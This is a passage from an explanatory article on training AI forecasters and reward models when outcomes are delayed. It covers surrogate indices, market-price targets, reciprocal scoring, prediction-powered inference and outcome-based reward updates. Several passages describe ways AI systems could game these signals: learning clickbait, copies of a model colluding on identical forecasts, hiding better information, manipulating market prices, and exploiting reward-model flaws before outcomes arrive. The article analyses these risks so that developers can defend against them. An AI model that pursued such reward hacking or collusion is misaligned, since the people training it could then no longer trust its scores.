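2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

In a randomized experiment, the estimated effect is therefore

effect = average index (treated) − average index (untreated)

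Suppose a teaching programme raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The calculation is right only under three assumptions. First, treated and untreated people must be comparable, which randomization ensures. Second, the early measurements must together satisfy the Prentice criterion. Third, the early measurements must predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older data. The second assumption fails if the teaching programme also makes pupils more persistent, and persistence helps them graduate without raising their scores. The index then misses that part of the effect.

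Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, in the late 1980s. Researchers had followed participants for nine years and found that the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and built an index from 13,725 people in three other parts of California. These are the estimates for different amounts of early data:

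| Quarters of data | Average effect so far, in points | Surrogate index estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's large early effect later faded, so extrapolating from the first 18 months would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80%. The index was fitted to data from the other places, which showed how much early employment tends to last.

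But Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year result. With one quarter, the index was much further from the truth than the simple average. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that researchers evaluating a new programme of the same kind know which measurements to use.

### What happens when companies optimize surrogates?

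Internet companies face this problem constantly, because they care whether people will still use a service in a year but most of their experiments last a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought changes that help in the short run seldom hurt in the long run. The early version of the long-term measure, such as the first week's activity, was often hard to beat as a surrogate.

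Netflix's data partly support this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 14 days of data from 200 tests to predict results at 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified as few as 65% of the changes that were clearly beneficial at 63 days. Agreement can be high despite these misses because most changes have no clear effect, and the results count as agreeing when neither shows one.

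The exceptions matter more for training than their rarity suggests. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, including the one against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

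A company that tests ordinary product changes may see few such reversals, but a model rewarded for the first month's activity learns whatever raises it, and clickbait is an easy way to do that. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative. If a new advertisement attracts clicks without making anyone want the product, clicks no longer predict purchases as they did. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because a misleading advertisement then has to raise both measures to look effective.

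Sigerson and colleagues describe a crude way to game an early measurement. In past experiments, people who were active on day 7 also tended to be active on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity without making anyone value the service more.

Hidden causes are another problem. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so this week's use seems to affect next year's use more than it does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can make a surrogate overstate long-term effects, even if the whole effect passes through the early measurements. In bad cases, a change that raises short-term use lowers long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a way to estimate long-term effects despite hidden causes,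 though it needs its own assumptions.

Some evidence suggests that an index can work as a target for decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. A rule based on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. A rule based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did about as well as one based on the true 18-month figures, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that this comparison had low statistical power and could have missed a real difference.

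### When is a market price a better target than the result?

A prediction market's price can stand in for the outcome on the day someone asks the question. If the price is 70 cents, a developer can train the model to answer 70% instead of waiting for an outcome of 0 or 1.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice between market prices and outcomes as training targets depends on how many similar events the training data contain. The price is the better target when there are few, because a single outcome is noisy. Outcomes become the better target when there are many, since their noise averages out but the market's shared errors remain.

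Suppose a group of events each has a 70% chance of happening. The market's prices are typically wrong by 10 points. Part of this is a 5-point error in the same direction on every event, and the rest varies at random. This is how far the average result and the average price would typically be from 70%:

| Similar events | Average result, error in points | Average price, error in points |
|---|---|---|
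| 1 | 45.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| 81 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

With these numbers, prices are better for up to 80 events, and results are better after that. The United States elects a president once every four years, so prices have a clear advantage there. A city's daily high temperature provides 81 results in less than three months, so results soon become better for forecasting it.

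A model trained only on prices can be more accurate than individual prices because it averages away their random errors, but it can't learn to avoid the 5-point error they share. For example, if traders underestimate technological progress, the model will too.

Developers can also mix the two targets:

target = (1 − w) × price + w × result

If the price has a shared error b, and a single result has variance s², the expected squared error of the average target over n events is (1 − w)²b² + w²s²/n, leaving out the price's random errors. The best weight for the results is

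w = b² / (b² + s²/n)

With b = 0.05 and s² = 0.21, the best weight on outcomes is 11% for ten similar events, 50% for 84 and 92% for 1,000. The weight should therefore shift gradually from ratings to outcomes as more events resolve. But nobody knows b in advance, and estimating it takes resolved events.

Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Halawi and colleagues (2024) that used both market prices and outcomes. If the market price implied a 60% chance and the event happened, the experiment counted any forecast from 60% to 75% as correct. The accepted range extended up to 15 points from the price towards the outcome. This kept the model from learning to answer 100% for every event that happened, but it also counted a well-founded forecast of 85% as wrong. Halawi and colleagues left out markets with few participants because their prices are less reliable.

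Other ways to use both signals are to reward the model based on the result while penalizing it for straying from the price, or to show it the price as evidence. Lee and colleagues support their advice with a simulation. They do not compare versions of the same language model trained on prices, on results and on a mixture of the two. That experiment would require few resources, because Polymarket has both signals for thousands of resolved questions.

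### Using a later price

The price can come from a later day than the forecast. Suppose someone asks in December whether a rocket will reach orbit by June, and the company will test the engine in February, with a 60% chance of success. The rocket has a 90% chance of reaching orbit if the test succeeds and 40% if it fails, so the right forecast in December is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

If the market is accurate, its price after the test will be either 90% or 40%, which also averages 70%. The variance of that price is 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the final result. To estimate the December probability equally well, a developer would need 3.5 times as many final results as post-test prices, which arrive months sooner. The advantage disappears if the market overreacts to tests, because the model then learns the overreaction.

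When no market exists, Lee and colleagues suggest using a model's own later forecast as the training signal, made after more news has come in. A March forecast draws on three more months of evidence than a December one, while a second December forecast would add nothing. This works even for questions with no clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT improved the teaching of English. But if a model always underestimates change, its March forecast will too, and training on that forecast will reinforce the error.

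People can also manipulate a market's price. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who knows that developers train on a market could place bets there to bias the resulting models. An agent with permission to trade can manipulate the price more directly, by buying until it matches the agent's own forecast. Both kinds of manipulation cost least in small markets.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

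When a question has no market and its outcome won't be known in time, one way to reward people's answers is to compare them with each other.

The economist Dražen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer then earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of a panel think that a vaccine will turn out to have harmful effects after 30 years, and the panel's average prediction was that only 25% would think so. The scores are

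- ln(0.40/0.25) = +0.47 for answering "yes"
- ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for answering "no"

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" expects more "yes" answers than someone who believes "no" does, so they also expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. Under Prelec's assumptions, an honest answer therefore has the best expected score if everyone else is honest too. The method tests only honesty, so the panel can still be wrong.

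Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a simpler method, reciprocal scoring, in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters each try to predict the other's typical forecast. If the groups can't communicate, the obvious strategy is to work out the best forecast and assume that the others will do the same. On questions that resolved, the researchers found that people with this incentive were about as accurate as people scored on the outcome.

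The weakness shows up when a forecaster knows something that the others don't. Suppose a model correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance but expects the other group to say 40%. These are its expected penalties, with squared error in both cases:

| Forecast | Penalty against the outcome | Penalty against the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

When a model has better information than the forecasters it is compared with, reciprocal scoring trains it to hide that information, even though scoring against the outcome would reward the model for using it. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters as a group underestimated AI progress, so a model that predicted it correctly would have lost points for disagreeing with them.

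Reciprocal scoring is also riskier for AI systems than for people. Two copies of one model could both learn to say 50% every time and get a perfect score without exchanging a message. Developers could discourage this by comparing the model's answers with a human panel's, or by mixing in questions that will soon resolve, without revealing which ones, and scoring those on the outcome.

### How can a few outcomes correct many ratings?

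If some outcomes are already known, a developer can use them to measure how wrong the ratings are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientists who have many computer predictions and few measurements. The same formula works for ratings:

corrected average = (average rating of pending cases) − (average of rating minus outcome in resolved cases)

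Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model's stock picks beat the market over a year. Raters look at 10,000 recent picks and give them an average chance of 62% of doing so. The raters had given an average of 63% to 200 similar picks whose year is already over, but only 55% of those beat the market. The raters were 8 points too optimistic about the older picks, so the corrected estimate for the recent ones is 54%.

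The correction removes the raters' average error, whatever its cause. The large number of ratings also makes the estimate more precise, but how much depends on how strongly ratings and outcomes are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, subtracting one from the other only adds noise, and the developer would do better to ignore the ratings.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the ratings an adjustable weight, λ:

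estimate = average outcome + λ × (average rating of pending cases − average rating of resolved cases)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the outcomes. With abundant ratings, the variance of the estimate is the variance of (outcome − λ × rating), divided by the number of outcomes. The best λ is the covariance of ratings and outcomes divided by the variance of the ratings. If their correlation is ρ, this leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the original variance. With 200 outcomes and a correlation of 0.6, the estimate is therefore as precise as one from

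200 / (1 − 0.6²) = 200 / 0.64 ≈ 312 outcomes

The table compares the two methods for 200 outcomes, assuming unlimited ratings that vary as much as the outcomes do:

| Correlation between ratings and outcomes | Equivalent number of outcomes, weight of 1 | Equivalent number of outcomes, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 312 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

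With a correlation of 0.3, the original method wastes more than a quarter of the outcomes. The adjustable weight prevents this, but weak ratings still add little. Even with a correlation of 0.6, an unlimited supply of ratings is worth only 112 extra outcomes. The first 10,000 ratings are worth about 109 of those, so collecting more would add almost nothing.

*PPI++* found the same pattern in real data on Amazon deforestation. When many observations were verified and relatively few were unverified, the original method did worse than ignoring the computer's predictions, and using the adjustable weight did better than either.

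Training can also remove the correlation that makes ratings useful. For the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings, first ratings had no significant correlation with what the customer gained. The best weight for the ratings would be close to zero in that case, so the estimate would rely almost entirely on the outcomes.

The ratings must not come from a model trained on the same 200 outcomes. Such a model would fit those cases unusually well, so its errors on them would be smaller than its errors elsewhere. A developer could train the model on half of the outcomes and measure its errors on the other half, but that leaves fewer outcomes for both training and measurement. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) introduced a method that uses the same small set of outcomes to train and correct a predictor, and found that it gave more precise results than splitting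 them.

### From a corrected average to a corrected reward

To improve GRPO training, a correction has to lower the scores of answers that raters overrate, such as confident ones, relative to the rest. Correcting only the average rating doesn't help, because GRPO compares answers within each group, and a change that applies equally to every rating cancels out.

*PPI++* gives a more general formula that can do this. Its loss measures how badly a model fits the data, and training tries to reduce it:

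corrected loss = (loss on resolved cases, using outcomes) + λ × (loss on pending cases, using ratings − loss on resolved cases, using ratings)

Suppose raters overrate a confident tone equally in both sets of cases. The ratings on pending cases then reward the model too much for sounding confident, but the last term subtracts the excess on average, so the model learns only what the outcomes support. This correction is imprecise when there are few outcomes. For example, 200 cases split evenly among ten kinds of answer leave only 20 to measure the raters' error on each kind.

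*DeDPO* (2026) applied this sort of correction to image generators, training them on preferences between images. It combined human labels with many cheap labels from other models. The corrected method did much better than treating the model labels as human, and it matched or beat training entirely on human labels. Human preferences were the truth in this experiment, and the model labels were the stand-in. The result shows that the correction can work in preference training, but not how well it works when outcomes are used to correct human ratings.

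The method also needs real cases for people to rate. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, points out that prediction-powered inference assumes a large set of unlabelled observations. If no doctor has ever given a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, there is no case to rate and no outcome to correct the rating with.

### When the first outcomes to arrive are unusual

The basic formula assumes that resolved cases are like pending ones. When outcomes are delayed, this is often false, because some outcomes become known sooner than others.

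Suppose raters estimate the chance that each of 1,000 new companies will fail within five years. Their average estimate is 35%, and the true figure is 40%. After one year, 100 companies have failed. These are the only resolved cases, since a company that is still open could fail later. Raters had given these 100 companies an average 50% chance of failing, so they seem to have been 50 points too optimistic. Adding 50 points to the overall average of 35% gives a corrected estimate of 85%.

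The correction has increased the error from 5 points to 45, and a larger sample would produce the same estimate with a narrower margin of error. The standard formula for that margin wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures only random variation.

Importance weighting can't fix this example. It works by giving more weight to the kinds of case that rarely resolve early, but here no successful company can resolve early at all. Developers have three better options:

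- They can use only companies founded at least five years ago, for which both results are known. Those companies faced different economic conditions, and raters may judge today's differently.
- They can change the question to failure within one year, which has an answer for every company. The one-year result then serves as a surrogate for the five-year one.
- If outcomes are expensive to collect but not late, they can choose at random which cases to investigate.

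Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, study how to combine a few final outcomes with many surrogates. They treat the other cases' final outcomes as missing data, so they don't need strong conditions on the surrogates, such as the Prentice criterion, that they consider almost always false in practice. With this method, the developer must still be able to explain why some outcomes are missing and others aren't.

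### Giving more weight to raters who have been right

Outcomes can also show which raters to trust. Suppose Ana's probabilities are typically wrong by 20 points and Ben's by 10, and their errors are independent. A simple average is typically wrong by about 11 points, which is worse than using Ben alone. The best weights are proportional to one over the squared error, so Ben gets 80% and Ana 20%. Their combined error is then about 9 points.

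Learning these weights takes a long time because outcomes are noisy. It would take more than 200 shared questions with chances near 50% for the expected gap between Ana's and Ben's Brier scores to become statistically significant. It is therefore safer to start with equal weights and adjust them gradually.

A developer can also fit a model that predicts outcomes from all the raters' scores. Each score is then an early measurement, and the model's prediction is a surrogate index. If events Ana puts at 80% happen only 60% of the time, the model can adjust her future ratings to match. The same method can weight several AI judges. It needs more known outcomes than raters, preferably many more.

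Weighting the raters differently cannot remove an error they all share, such as the superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress. Superforecasters built their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly quickly, and a good record on those may be only weak evidence of accuracy about events a decade away.

Raters can also improve their records without improving their judgement. If they choose their own questions, they can pick easy ones, so developers should compare raters only on questions they all answered. Giving nearly all the weight to whoever ranks first would encourage extreme forecasts, as winner-takes-all contests do, because such forecasts improve the chance of ranking first.

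### Updating the reward model as outcomes arrive

A reward model trained on ratings doesn't have to keep the raters' mistakes forever. Developers can retrain it as results come in:

1. Save each answer along with its rating, its date and the version of the model that wrote it.
2. When the outcome arrives, calculate the score that the answer deserved.
3. Retrain the reward model on these scores, while continuing to use corrected ratings for the cases still pending.
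4. Test it on resolved cases that it hasn't seen.
5. Use it to train the current version of the policy.

The live system of Han and colleagues uses each day's outcomes to update the forecasting model directly, without a reward model. When outcomes take much longer than a day, a reward model trained on past outcomes can score the current model's new outputs. Suppose raters turn out to have overrated stock picks based on recent price rises. The updated reward model can give lower scores to new picks of that kind, even if the current model explains them in a different style. However, the reward model may learn the wrong pattern. If most of last year's bad picks happened to be airlines, it may give low scores to airline picks in general.

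Corrections based on outcomes always lag behind the current policy. If outcomes take 12 months and developers update the policy every month, the latest results are for a version that is 12 updates old. A new way of getting undeserved high scores from the reward model can spread for a year before any outcome counts against it. Developers can limit the damage by penalizing the policy for moving far from versions whose results are known, much as RLHF penalizes drift from the starting model, but this slows improvement.

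### Comparing the methods

| Method | Outcomes needed | Remaining bias | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index | Older cases with early measurements and final outcomes | Effects that bypass the measurements | Raise a measurement without improving the outcome |
| Market price | None, except to check the market | Errors that traders share | Move the price by betting |
| Scoring against other forecasters | None | Errors that forecasters share | Collude, or report the expected consensus |
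| Correcting ratings with outcomes | Often a few hundred, from typical cases | Small on average if the cases are typical, possibly huge if not | Do well only on the cases that will resolve first |
| Weighting raters by track record | Often hundreds per rater | Errors that raters share | Choose easy questions or gamble on extreme forecasts |
| Updating the reward model | A steady supply | Mistakes too recent for outcomes to reveal | Exploit a new flaw before the results arrive |

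Methods that train without outcomes still need some outcomes for checking. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. A few are enough to test an index, but learning one from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the first results look bad, so their long-term records contain few failures. A developer can avoid this by choosing at random, before seeing any early results, which cases to follow to the end.
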